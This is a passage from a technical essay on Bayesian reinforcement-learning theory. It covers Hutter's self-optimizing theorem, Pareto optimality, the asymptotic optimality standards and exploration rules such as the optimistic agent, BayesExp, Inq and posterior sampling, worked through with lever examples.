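This applies to the infinite list of levers in which the risky lever starts giving reward at step n under candidate Aₙ and never does under B. Any finite part of the list has a latest starting step. A learner can pull the safe lever until that step and then test the risky one once, and the reward lost by doing so vanishes as γ approaches 1. Every finite part is therefore learnable, and so is the whole list. For any fixed γ, the Bayes-optimal agent still fails to discover the risky lever's reward under some Aₙ. But it tests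 for longer when γ is higher, so it discovers the reward under any given Aₙ once γ is high enough.

### The theorem and its proof

If a finite or countable class is learnable and the prior gives every environment in it a positive probability, then the Bayes-optimal policies for that prior, one for each γ, learn the class.

The proof rests on Hutter's value-difference inequality. Let w be the prior probability of an environment ν, and let π be any policy. Then

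regret of the Bayes-optimal policy in ν ≤ (Bayesian regret of π) / w.

The inequality follows from two comparisons:

w × (regret of the Bayes-optimal policy in ν) ≤ Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy ≤ Bayesian regret of π.

The first holds because the left-hand side is one term of the average and, as before, no term is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret of all policies. Dividing by w gives the result.

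Now let π be the policy π_γ from a family that learns the class. If the class is finite, the Bayesian regret of π_γ is a weighted average of finitely many numbers that all tend to 0, so it also tends to 0. Since the prior w doesn't change with γ, the right-hand side of the inequality tends to 0, and so does the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy in ν. Because ν could be any member of the class, this completes the proof for finite classes.

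A countable class needs one more step, because with infinitely many environments there may be no single γ beyond which every regret is small. For any ε > 0, some finite set of environments has a total prior probability of at least 1 − ε. The remaining environments contribute at most ε to the Bayesian regret, since no regret exceeds 1. Once γ is close enough to 1, the regret in each environment in the finite set is below ε, so the Bayesian regret is below 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the Bayesian regret tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

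The agent never has to know or compute the comparison policy, which appears only in the proof. So to show that a Bayes-optimal agent does well in the long run, it is enough to describe some simple learner that does, such as one that acts at random for a while and then commits. But the theorem can't establish that a class is learnable, and it gives no guarantee for a class that isn't.

The result also does not depend on which positive prior the agent has. Two agents with very different priors over the same learnable class may need very different amounts of patience, but the regret of both tends to 0. The guarantee does not cover an environment to which the prior assigns probability zero. Such an environment adds nothing to Bayesian regret, so a Bayes-optimal policy may do arbitrarily badly there.

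The guarantee also depends on the whole list of candidates, not only on the true one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent in an ordinary bandit can stay with a poor lever indefinitely if its prior gives enough weight to environments in which any other choice leads to zero reward forever. The class of all bandits is learnable, but adding those environments makes it unlearnable. Leike and Hutter call the agent's prior dogmatic, but it is "non-dogmatic" in the sense used by *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which requires only that every candidate have a positive probability.

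### The bound at work

In the safe-lever example with a prior of 0.1 on A, suppose the comparison policy tries the risky lever once and then acts on the result. Its regret is 0 under A and 0.6(1 − γ) under B, where the failed test loses 0.6 in reward on the first step only. Its Bayesian regret is therefore 0.9 × 0.6(1 − γ) = 0.54(1 − γ). Dividing this by the prior of A gives a bound of 5.4(1 − γ) on the Bayes-optimal agent's regret under A.

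| γ | Bayesian regret of trying once | Bound on the agent's regret under A | Agent's actual regret under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.0054 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.00054 | 0.0054 | 0 |

At γ = 0.9 the bound is useless, because no policy that uses these two levers sensibly could lose more than 0.4, the regret from never testing. At γ = 0.99 the bound is only 0.054. An agent that never tests has a regret of 0.4 under A, so the Bayes-optimal agent must test. The bound drops below 0.4 when γ passes 0.926, which is exactly where the agent with this prior begins to test, so the inequality is tight in this example.

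Because of the factor of one over the prior, the agent may have to be very patient for the bound to be small. If A has a prior of 0.1, the agent's expected lifetime, 1/(1 − γ), must be about 540 steps to bring the bound under A down to 0.01. If A has a prior of 0.001, it must be about 60,000 steps. When A's prior is 0.1, B's is 0.9, and the bound under B is only 0.6(1 − γ), or 0.006 at γ = 0.99. The agent does test at that γ, so its actual regret under B is 0.006.

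The theorem also limits the damage from giving up on a good lever too soon. In the example with two levers that pay out at random and an even prior, the comparison policy can be the trial of 100 pulls described earlier. At γ = 0.9999, that policy has a regret of about 0.001 under B and almost none under A, so its Bayesian regret is about 0.0005. Dividing by the prior of 0.5 bounds the Bayes-optimal policy's regret at about 0.001 under either candidate. Under A, each pull of the second lever lowers expected reward by 0.3, so the Bayes-optimal agent can spend at most about a third of one per cent of its discounted time on that lever, in expectation. A run of failures can still make it abandon the better lever, but the probability of this happening early must be small.

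### A rate for MDPs

We can't tell from a limit alone how long the agent must run before its regret is small. Tewari criticizes asymptotic results in general for this, and argues for bounds that hold after a finite time. Hutter gives such a bound for his ergodic MDPs, using the agent's average undiscounted reward over a lifespan of m steps.

Under his comparison policy, the agent takes random actions for the first k steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the best policy for these estimates. If the MDP has S states and A actions, and p is the smallest non-zero transition probability, random actions take the agent from any state to any other within S − 1 steps with a probability of at least (p/A)^(S−1). The expected number of times the agent sees each possible transition therefore grows in proportion to k, and the errors in its estimates shrink in proportion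 to 1/√k. The best policy for the estimated MDP then earns less per step than the optimal policy by an amount of the same order.

The random phase lowers the average reward by at most k/m. A longer phase increases this loss but reduces the loss from estimation errors. The two losses are of the same order when k is about m^(2/3), and the total loss per step is then at most a constant times m^(−1/3).

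The value-difference inequality implies that the Bayes-optimal policy for m steps has the same rate over any finite class of ergodic MDPs, with a constant at most 1/w times as large, where w is the prior probability of the true environment. This requires a finite class because each environment has its own constant, and infinitely many constants may have no upper bound.

The bound shrinks slowly, with a tenfold reduction requiring a lifetime a thousand times as long. The constant can also be very large. For example, with five states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the guaranteed chance of reaching a given state within four steps is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Hutter says he did not try to optimise this learner's performance, and later work on MDPs has found much sharper rates.

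### A new policy for each horizon, or one policy for life

This rate comes from the first of two theorems in Hutter's paper. Each lifespan m has its own Bayes-optimal policy, and the average reward of these policies approaches the best possible as m grows. The version with γ is the same, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of m. Both versions compare agents with larger and larger values of m or γ, each fixed before the agent starts. They don't imply that any single agent improves as it runs, and the safe-lever agent with a γ of 0.9 and a prior of 0.1 on A never improves.

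Hutter regards this as a weakness, and his second theorem concerns a single policy. The agent weights the reward at step k by γ_k, where the weights are fixed in advance and have a finite sum. Its future value at step k is the weighted average of its rewards from then on. Hutter proves that if some policies, started at step k, have a future value that approaches the optimum in every candidate as k grows, then the future value of the Bayes-optimal policy also approaches the optimum, with probability 1.

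The proof uses the same inequality at step k, with the posterior of the true environment in place of its prior. The bound therefore contains a factor of one over this posterior, which stays finite because, as the supermartingale argument showed, the posterior converges to a positive number with probability 1. For a finite class, with probability at least 1 − d, the posterior never falls below d times the prior, so the bound is never more than a factor of 1/d worse than the original.

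For ergodic MDPs, the theorem applies if the ratio γ_{k+1}/γ_k tends to 1, as it does for the weights 1/k². With these weights, about half of the remaining weight at step 1,000 falls on the next 1,000 steps, and about half at step one million falls on the next million. The agent therefore looks further ahead as time passes, and it can explore for longer and longer periods while using a shrinking share of its remaining value.

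Geometric discounting, which uses the weights γ^k with a fixed γ, does not satisfy the condition, because the ratio is always γ. At γ = 0.99, half of the remaining weight falls on the next 69 steps, whatever the agent's age. Better estimates require longer exploration, but 69 steps of random exploration would forfeit up to half of the agent's future value at step one million, just as they would at step one.

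The safe-lever example shows the difference. With a prior of 0.1 on A, an agent that tests at step k gains 0.4 on every step from k onwards if A is true and loses 0.6 once if B is true. Its expected gain over never testing is

0.04 × (total weight from step k onwards) − 0.54 × (weight of step k).

Under geometric discounting, the ratio of the two weights is constant, so the expected gain from testing the risky lever never changes sign, and at γ = 0.9 it is negative. With weights 1/k², the weight of step k becomes negligible relative to the total weight of later steps as k grows. The expected gain is positive from step 13 and highest at step 26, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the safe lever 25 times and then tests the risky one.

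The comparison policies must do well when started from the history that the Bayes-optimal agent has actually reached. At γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never tests the risky lever, so the lever is still untested in that history. Any policy that starts from there must either lose some value under B by testing soon or lose some under A by waiting, and with a fixed γ the two losses can't both tend to 0. A policy that tests at the very first step does have optimal future value under both candidates from the second step onwards, but it gets this along its own history, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. Because the Bayes-optimal agent's history is hard to predict, Hutter notes that one usually has to prove the condition for all histories. Ergodic MDPs allow this because exploration can begin again from any state.

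With the weights 1/k², the first step alone carries about 61 per cent of the total weight, so the single policy's regret over the agent's whole life needn't be small. The second theorem concerns only the future value from the point the agent has reached, so it is a result about asymptotic optimality. The first theorem counts every step of the agent's life but needs a new policy for each horizon. An agent can't avoid choosing between these guarantees simply by moving its horizon outwards as it ages, and Hutter warns that doing so can lead to very poor performance.

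Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to agents that don't discount but can only collect a finite total reward. The remaining reward then shrinks to zero under every policy, which makes differences in value uninformative, so they instead use the ratio of a policy's remaining reward to the best achievable. If some policies bring this ratio to 1 in every candidate environment, an agent that maximises its expected ratio does so too.

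### Pareto optimality

Hutter also proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal for every class, learnable or not. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every candidate and strictly better in at least one. Since every candidate has a positive prior, such a policy would have a higher prior-weighted average value than the Bayes-optimal policy. But that average is a policy's value in the mixture, which the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes, so no such policy exists.

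Pareto optimality excludes some wasteful behaviour. With the safe and risky levers, a policy that tries the risky lever twice before accepting that it gives nothing is not Pareto-optimal, because trying once does just as well under A and better under B. But never trying the risky lever is Pareto-optimal at every γ, because any policy that tries it earns less under B. A Pareto-optimal agent can therefore have a regret of 0.4 under A, however close γ is to 1.

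Hutter strengthens the property to balanced Pareto optimality, which takes the sizes of gains and losses into account. If a rival policy does worse than the Bayes-optimal policy in only one candidate, its gain in any other candidate is at most that loss multiplied by the prior of the first candidate divided by the prior of the other. At γ = 0.9, testing the risky lever loses 0.06 under B compared with never testing, and B is nine times as probable as A. The gain under A can therefore be at most 0.54, and it is 0.4. Leike points out that balanced Pareto optimality coincides with Bayes optimality, so it depends on the prior in the same way.

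Leike and Hutter object that plain Pareto optimality is trivial in very broad classes, because every policy has it. Suppose a rival dominates some policy π in a class that contains all computable environments. Then there is a first history after which the two policies choose different actions and the rival does better. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is computable, so it belongs to the class, but π does strictly better in it than the rival, which contradicts the assumption that the rival dominates π. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" because they prevent a policy from being dominated. They can be finite-state POMDPs, so the result also holds for much smaller classes. Leike later extended the proof to stochastic policies.

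With a short list of candidates, some policies usually have no such buddy, which is why the policy that tries the risky lever twice fails the test above. But that policy becomes Pareto-optimal if we add a third candidate in which, after a failed first pull of the risky lever, a second pull brings a reward of 1 forever and anything else brings 0 forever. This holds however small the new candidate's prior is, because the definition of Pareto optimality doesn't use the prior.

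Leike and Hutter conclude that no nontrivial optimality result remains for AIXI that is independent of the choice of prior. The self-optimizing theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because no policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments. For a learnable class, the theorem does provide such a result, since it holds for every positive prior and rules out any family of policies that never tests the risky lever.

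## Which exploration rules make the agent eventually act optimally?

With a fixed γ, a Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring too soon, as it does in the safe-lever example. Moving γ closer to 1 would fix this, but the task may determine γ, for instance if γ is the agent's chance of surviving each step. We can instead change the rule for choosing actions so that the agent explores more than its prior justifies. Several such rules make the agent eventually act optimally. On average under the prior, none can earn more discounted reward than the Bayes-optimal policy, and some earn much less.

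### What counts as acting optimally in the end

Call the difference between the best achievable future value and the agent's own future value, both measured from the history it has reached, the gap. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for a policy in a class of environments:

- Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap tends to 0 in every environment in the class.
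- Under weak asymptotic optimality, the average of the gap over the first n steps tends to 0 as n grows.

In stochastic environments, each limit must hold with probability 1.

Leike gives an example that separates the two. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good lever at all other steps. The gap is at least 1 − γ at every bad pull, however late, so the policy isn't strongly optimal. But the bad pulls become so rare that the average gap tends to 0.

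Leike also uses a third standard, asymptotic optimality in mean, under which the expected gap tends to 0. An agent can meet it and still make serious mistakes forever, as long as their probability tends to 0. Posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a candidate from the posterior and follows that candidate's optimal policy for a while, meets this standard.

All three standards measure the agent's performance only "from its position", in the words of *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), so damage it has already done doesn't count against it. Leike proves that if the environment always lets the agent recover, optimality in mean makes undiscounted regret grow more slowly than the number of steps, provided that the discount weights never increase or reach zero and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. His recovery condition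 is demanding when γ is fixed, because the time available for a recovery doesn't grow as the agent ages.

### The limits of deterministic rules

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The result holds for any computable discounting, and the proof is easy to follow with γ = 0.9.

In environment μ, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. An agent about to choose down three times in a row has a future value of at most 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36, which is about 0.14 below the optimal value of 0.5. A strongly optimal policy therefore never chooses down three times in a row after some step T.

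Environment ν behaves like μ until the agent chooses down three times in a row after step T. The third down and every later one give a reward of 1. The policy never triggers this change, so its history is the same in ν as in μ, and its value is at most 0.5. An agent that kept choosing down would get 0 twice and then 1 at every later step, for a value of 0.81. The gap therefore remains at least 0.31 forever.

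This argument can fail for a randomised policy. Suppose the agent chooses down with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. A run of three downs starting at step t has probability about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many such runs. Yet its chance of choosing down at each step tends to 0, and so does the gap in μ. The agent must make a new random choice at every step, because if it committed to all three downs at once, its future value would drop by a fixed amount at the start of every run.

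Deterministic policies can still meet the weak standard. For a fixed γ, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that acts as if the true environment were the first one on its list that matches the history, and that also explores in increasingly rare bursts. This agent's policy is not computable, and no computable policy can meet the standard. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that calculates the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action.

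No agent can meet even the weak standard if the horizon grows too quickly. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t falls on the next t steps. An agent that starts exploring at step t and continues for a horizon of that length has spent half of its steps exploring by step 2t, so the average gap can't tend to 0. Very similar weights helped the Bayes-optimal agent in ergodic MDPs, where a fixed amount of exploration is enough for any given accuracy, but in the larger class an agent may have to explore for a whole horizon to find something worthwhile.

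| Class of environments | Discounting | Strong standard | Weak standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | Fixed γ | Attainable by a deterministic policy | Attainable |
| Finite, stochastic | Fixed γ | Attainable by a randomised policy | Attainable |
| All computable | Fixed γ | Attainable only by a randomised policy | Attainable by a deterministic policy |
| All computable | Weights 1/(k(k+1)) | Not attainable by a deterministic policy | Not attainable by a deterministic policy |

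The impossibility proof works only if the class contains a suitable ν for every possible T. A short list of candidates does not, so the proof doesn't apply to it, and a simple deterministic rule is enough to make the agent eventually act optimally.

### The optimistic agent

The agent that Sunehag and Hutter propose for a finite class of deterministic environments uses no prior. It calculates the optimal value in every candidate environment and picks the candidate where this value is highest. It then follows the optimal policy for that candidate until an observation or reward contradicts the candidate. When that happens, it discards every candidate that doesn't match the history and chooses again from the rest in the same way.

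In the safe-lever example, the optimal value is 1 under A and 0.6 under B. The agent picks A and pulls the risky lever, regardless of γ and of how improbable A seems. If B is true, the missing reward rules out A, and the agent pulls the safe lever from the second step on.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that from some step onwards this agent acts exactly optimally. The proof has three parts:

1. The candidates run out of chances to be wrong. Each elimination removes at least one candidate, so there are finitely many eliminations. After the last one, the agent's chosen candidate, ν*, matches everything it observes for ever. The true environment μ also stays on the list, because it can never contradict the history.

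2. The choice of ν* remains the most optimistic one as time passes. Suppose that at some later step another surviving candidate had a higher optimal value. Both candidates match the history, so they agree about the rewards in between. A policy that copied the agent's actions up to that step and then switched would have had a higher value in the other candidate from the start, and the agent would have picked that candidate instead. This step relies on geometric discounting, under which the passage of time doesn't change how the agent ranks future reward streams.

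3. The agent's future value in μ equals its value in ν*, because the two environments produce the same rewards under its policy. That value is the highest achievable in any surviving candidate. Since μ is one of these, it is at least the highest achievable in μ.

The optimistic agent may never identify the true candidate, but this doesn't prevent it from eventually acting optimally. Unlike a certainty-equivalent controller, it can't keep acting on a candidate that underestimates the achievable reward, because it would choose the true candidate, which has a higher optimal value, first.

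The proof fails for infinite lists of candidates. For example, a list could contain B, under which the risky lever never gives rewards, and A₁, A₂, A₃, ..., where the lever starts to give rewards at step n under Aₙ. The agent picks A₁ at step 1, A₂ at step 2, and so on. If B is true, the agent pulls the risky lever forever and earns nothing, while the safe lever would have given 0.6 each time. If B is true but the list contains only B and the first N of the other candidates, the agent stops pulling the risky lever after N pulls.

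### How many bad steps?

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. They use values without the factor 1 − γ, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). On that scale, if |M| is the number of candidates, the number of bad steps is at most

|M| × ln(ε(1 − γ)) / (γ − 1).

With 10 candidates, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10 × 4.605/0.1, or about 460 steps. This ε corresponds to a tolerance of 0.01 on the normalised scale. If we keep that normalised tolerance and raise γ to 0.99, the bound rises to about 4,600 steps.

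The bound comes from looking one effective horizon ahead. At a γ of 0.9, rewards more than 44 steps away carry less than one per cent of the total weight. If the agent's chosen candidate survives the next 44 steps, the agent earns what that candidate predicts over those steps, and later rewards can change the result by at most 0.01. The gap can therefore exceed the tolerance only within the 44 steps before an elimination. Each elimination removes a candidate, so the number of such steps is at most the number of candidates times the effective horizon. The formula gives slightly more than 440 because it replaces −ln γ with the smaller number 1 − γ.

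This bound limits the number of bad steps but not when they occur. A false candidate may match the true environment for a million steps before the agent can eliminate it, and the agent's expected reward can fall below optimal again just before that happens. The number of bad steps also doesn't measure how much value the agent loses at each one, which can be almost all of it.

### Optimism when outcomes are random

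Random outcomes rarely contradict a candidate outright, since even a lever that pays out with probability 0.9 can fail ten times in a row. The stochastic version of the agent therefore permanently discards a candidate when the probability of the observed outcomes under that candidate falls below a fraction z of their highest probability under any candidate. The agent picks the most attractive remaining candidate at every step, because a candidate can now stop being the most attractive without being discarded.

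Bad luck can make the agent discard the true environment. The chance that any one other candidate's likelihood ever reaches 1/z times that of the true environment is at most z, by the same argument about a gambler's stake that we used for the posterior. Summing over the other candidates bounds the chance of discarding the true environment by z(|M| − 1). If the true environment is kept, every other candidate is either discarded or its predictions about the agent's own policy converge to those of the true environment. The value the agent expects in its chosen candidate then approaches what it actually earns, and the rest of the argument is as before. The gap therefore falls below any given tolerance and stays there with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1).

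With 10 candidates and a z of 0.001, the risk of failure is at most 0.9 per cent. With the million or so candidates that twenty yes-or-no features produce, z must be about one in a hundred million to keep the risk near one per cent. This smaller z increases learning time only moderately. Suppose B is true in the example of a lever that pays out with probability 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B. Each pull then reduces the logarithm of A's likelihood ratio to B by 0.51 on average, so the agent needs about 14 pulls to discard A at a z of 0.001 and about 36 at one in a hundred million.

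In the same example, the Bayes-optimal agent with a γ of 0.9 wrongly abandons the first lever in at least 1 per cent of lifetimes when A is true. The optimistic agent with a z of 0.001 abandons it only after five failures at the start, or equally strong evidence against A later, and this happens in at most 0.1 per cent of lifetimes when A is true.

That is still not strong asymptotic optimality, because a fixed z leaves a fixed risk of permanent failure. Sunehag and Hutter also do not bound the number of bad steps in classes of stochastic environments, which they leave to future work.

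### Exploring to gain information

An optimistic agent goes wherever a surviving candidate environment has a high value, however little evidence supports that candidate. Under other rules, the agent keeps the Bayesian posterior and explores when there is something to learn.

These rules measure uncertainty by the entropy of the posterior, which is the sum of −p ln p over the candidates, where p is a candidate's probability. The expected information gain of a plan is how much the agent expects the plan's results to reduce this entropy. In the safe-lever example, a prior of 0.1 on A gives an entropy of 0.325. Pulling the risky lever reduces it to 0, and pulling the safe lever leaves it unchanged. Leike contrasts this with an older idea, in which the agent seeks the observations it finds hardest to predict. Such an agent could keep watching pure noise, such as coin tosses, forever, even though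 the expected information gain is zero because every candidate predicts the noise equally well.

The total information an agent can expect to gain over its lifetime is at most the entropy of its prior. For N equally likely candidate environments, that entropy is ln N nats, or about 2.3 nats for ten candidates.

BayesExp, which Lattimore defined in 2013 and Leike describes, alternates between exploring and exploiting. The designer chooses a sequence of thresholds ε_t that falls slowly to 0. If the most informative plan has an expected information gain above ε_t, the agent follows it for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise, the agent takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again.

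BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class, including stochastic ones, if the length of an exploration phase divided by ε_t grows more slowly than t. This is roughly because the total expected information gain cannot exceed the prior entropy. Each phase has an expected gain of more than ε_t, so the expected number of phases by step t is at most about (prior entropy)/ε_t. Multiplying this by the phase length bounds the expected time spent exploring, and the condition makes that a vanishing fraction of the first t steps. At a fixed γ, the thresholds ε_t = 1/√t satisfy the condition.

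BayesExp doesn't meet the strong standard, even with two candidates. When B is true in the earlier example of two levers that pay out at random, the second lever is better, and the agent soon prefers it. But A's probability never reaches exactly 0, and only the first lever provides evidence. Eventually ε_t falls below what the agent could learn from a phase on the first lever, so it pulls that lever for a whole horizon and loses 0.1 per pull. These phases become rarer but never stop, and the gap is close to 0.1 at the start of each one.

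### The Inquisitive agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, removed this defect by letting the agent explore at random without committing itself. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length. An m-step expedition is the plan for m steps that has the highest expected information gain. At each step, Inq may start a new expedition or take the next action of one that could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the action that a given m-step expedition prescribes with probability

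min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant that sets how readily it explores. The gain is the one that Inq expected at the expedition's starting point. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term limits the total exploration probability. An m-step expedition has at most m possible starting points, so expeditions of length m have a combined probability of at most 1/(m(m + 1)), and these bounds add up to 1 over all m. The second term reduces exploration as the agent has less left to learn.

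To complete an expedition, Inq must choose to continue it at every step. In a three-step expedition, the probability of each choice is at most 1/36, so the chance of completing a particular expedition through these choices alone is at most one in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient. But like the agent that picks each down separately, Inq can complete long explorations infinitely often without its value ever dropping sharply at the start of one.

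Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, stochastic ones included. The theorem requires that the true environment has a positive prior, that the prior has finite entropy, which every finite list satisfies, and that the horizon doesn't grow without limit. A fixed γ is enough for the last condition. The proof runs as follows:

1. The posterior of the true environment stays above some positive number with probability 1.
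2. If Inq kept a substantial probability of exploring, it would complete infinitely many informative expeditions. The total information is finite, so the probability of exploring must tend to 0.
3. Exploration then fades only because even the most informative expeditions have little left to teach. Inq's predictions over any fixed number of steps therefore approach the truth for every plan, including plans it doesn't follow.
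4. With accurate predictions about all plans, the Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq almost always takes it.

A purely Bayesian agent lacks the third step, because it learns to predict only the results of its own policy. In the safe-lever example with η = 1, the one-step expedition alone makes Inq pull the risky lever with probability 0.325 at every step until it has pulled it.

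Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent whose horizon grows without limit can meet the strong standard in this class, because the horizon might grow faster than the agent can learn, but they haven't proved it. Inq isn't computable for the class of all computable environments. It would be computable for a finite class, though exact planning can still take a lot of computation.

They also tested an approximate version in simulated grids. One cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 each time the agent entered that cell. The agents used a γ of 0.99 and planned only six steps ahead, with 600 random samples per decision. Results were averaged over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and posterior sampling performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp again performed about equally well, and Inq did better than posterior sampling. Cohen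 and colleagues think this is probably because posterior sampling often draws a candidate in which the dispenser is more than six steps away. The agent then sees no reward within reach and moves at random, whereas the other two always have a reason to visit new cells.

This supports using information gain to guide exploration, but it hardly tests the theorem that distinguishes Inq. The two agents with different theoretical guarantees performed alike. Exploring a grid well mostly means visiting new cells, and plans of at most six steps rule out long expeditions.

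### The price under the prior

The table shows how much prior-weighted value each rule loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. It uses the safe lever with a prior of 0.1 on A and γ = 0.9, where the Bayes-optimal value is 0.6.

| Rule | When it first pulls the risky lever | Value given up under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never | 0 |
| Optimistic | Step 1 | 0.014 |
| BayesExp with ε_t = 1/√t | Step 10 | 0.005 to 0.13 |
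| Inq with η = 1 | Within about three steps on average | At least 0.012 |

The range for BayesExp depends on how it breaks ties between actions. Its exploration phase at step 10 lasts 11 steps, but the first pull gives the agent its answer, and after that every action is equally uninformative. The agent gives up 0.005 if it breaks these ties in favour of reward, and 0.13 if it keeps pulling the risky lever until the phase ends. Inq can also waste some steps, because it may continue an expedition that began before the answer was known.

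The rules differ more when the agent has strong reasons to doubt a candidate. If A's prior is 0.001, a test has an expected information gain of only 0.008. BayesExp with the same thresholds then waits until about step 16,000, when the reward lost to testing, discounted to the first step, is negligible. The optimistic agent still tests at once and loses 0.06. It can always be led to test a candidate first by that candidate's high predicted reward, even if the candidate is improbable.

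Leike describes a bandit in which exploring loses far more reward. One lever always gives slightly less than 1, such as 0.99. Of n other levers, one always gives 1 and the rest give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Leike uses the example to argue against posterior sampling, but the optimistic agent also tries the n levers one by one. With ten of them and a γ of 0.9, its prior-weighted value is 0.65, while the Bayes-optimal agent takes the sure 0.99. With a hundred, its value falls to 0.10. But the optimistic agent eventually earns 1 per step, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps earning 0.99.

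At a γ of 0.9, searching is a much worse choice than not searching if the prior is sound. With ten levers and a γ of 0.999, searching has a prior-weighted value of 0.9955, which is higher than 0.99, so the Bayes-optimal agent also searches.

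## How does the cost of learning grow with the number of candidates?

An agent that has to find the one good lever among n needs about n/2 pulls on average, so doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the number of pulls. In other problems, an agent can find the right candidate among a million in twenty steps. The reward lost to learning depends on how many candidates each observation helps to rule out and how much reward the agent gives up to get it. Many of the known bounds concern posterior sampling, which is probably the simplest Bayesian rule that keeps exploring.

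### Acting on a random draw

Thompson proposed posterior sampling for bandits in 1933, and it often goes by the name Thompson sampling. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one candidate at random, with probabilities given by the current posterior.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that candidate for one effective horizon.
3. Update the posterior with everything observed, and draw again.

In the safe-lever example with a prior of 0.1 on A, each draw picks A with probability 0.1, and the agent pulls the risky lever only when it draws A. Pulling the safe lever leaves A's probability at 0.1, so the chance of testing the risky lever doesn't shrink. On average, the agent goes through nine safe phases before the first test, or about 400 steps at γ = 0.9 with phases of 44 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior and γ never tests the risky lever.

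Some algorithms explore because their designers add a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions. Posterior sampling needs no bonus, because the agent's uncertainty about the environment makes its actions random. If a policy is optimal under candidates with a combined probability of 5 per cent, the agent tries that policy in about 5 per cent of its phases. As evidence lowers that probability, the agent tries the policy less often.

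Leike and colleagues prove that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of environments, with any discounting. Like a Bayes-optimal agent, a posterior-sampling agent learns to predict only the results of its own policy, but that policy randomly mixes the optimal policies for all surviving candidates. If the posterior probability of a candidate ν stays at or above w, the agent follows ν's optimal policy over the coming horizon with probability at least w². The bound is squared because a horizon that starts in the middle of a phase runs into the next one, so the agent must draw ν in both phases. If the surviving candidates' predictions for the agent's own policy differ by at most d, their predictions for ν's optimal policy differ by at most d/w², which tends to 0 as d does.

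The surviving candidates therefore come to agree about the value of one another's optimal policies. Let μ be the true environment and ρ the candidate that the agent has drawn. Then

best value in μ ≈ value of μ's optimal policy in ρ ≤ best value in ρ ≈ value of ρ's optimal policy in μ.

So the drawn policy is nearly optimal in the true environment, even if ρ is false.

Posterior sampling does not meet the strong standard in every countable class. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent can earn 0.5 per step by staying put or take a two-step path that gives no reward along the way. Under the k-th candidate, the path leads to a better reward after step k, but in the true environment it never does. Each failed attempt rules out only those candidates with k already past, so the agent keeps trying forever. After the first step of each attempt, it would do better to turn back, but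 it follows the sampled candidate's policy for a whole phase. At γ = 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 of its future value each time by continuing. If there are only finitely many candidates, the attempts eventually stop.

### Recovering from mistakes

Leike and colleagues derive low total regret from asymptotic optimality by assuming that the environment is recoverable. This means that if an agent follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal one, its expected future value approaches, as t grows, that of an agent that acted optimally from the start. Under this assumption and the conditions on discounting described earlier, the undiscounted regret of posterior sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps.

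With a fixed γ, even a recovery that takes one unrewarded step always loses 1 − γ of future value, so many harmless MDPs fail this condition. The condition holds in every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states if the agent's horizon grows without limit. For example, the horizon grows this way if the reward at step t is weighted by e^(−√t)/√t. At step 10,000, about 99 per cent of the remaining weight then falls on the next 940 steps, and at step one million on the next 9,200. The horizon therefore grows, but it shrinks relative to the number of steps already taken.

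The theorem gives no rate of learning. It applies to every countable class, including classes in which learning takes arbitrarily long, so it doesn't show how much an extra candidate slows learning.

### N environments with nothing in common

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a finite-time bound on sample complexity for N arbitrary candidate environments. Sample complexity is the number of steps at which the learner's expected future value falls short of the optimum by more than a tolerance e. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever candidate is true.

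Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), looks for disagreements that matter:

1. Among the optimal policies for the surviving candidates, MERL finds the one whose predicted value differs most between two survivors.
2. If the difference exceeds e/4, MERL follows that policy for about one horizon and compares the reward it collects with both predictions.
3. If the difference is smaller, MERL takes one step of the optimal policy for the first survivor on the list.
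4. MERL removes a candidate once its accumulated prediction errors are too large to put down to chance.

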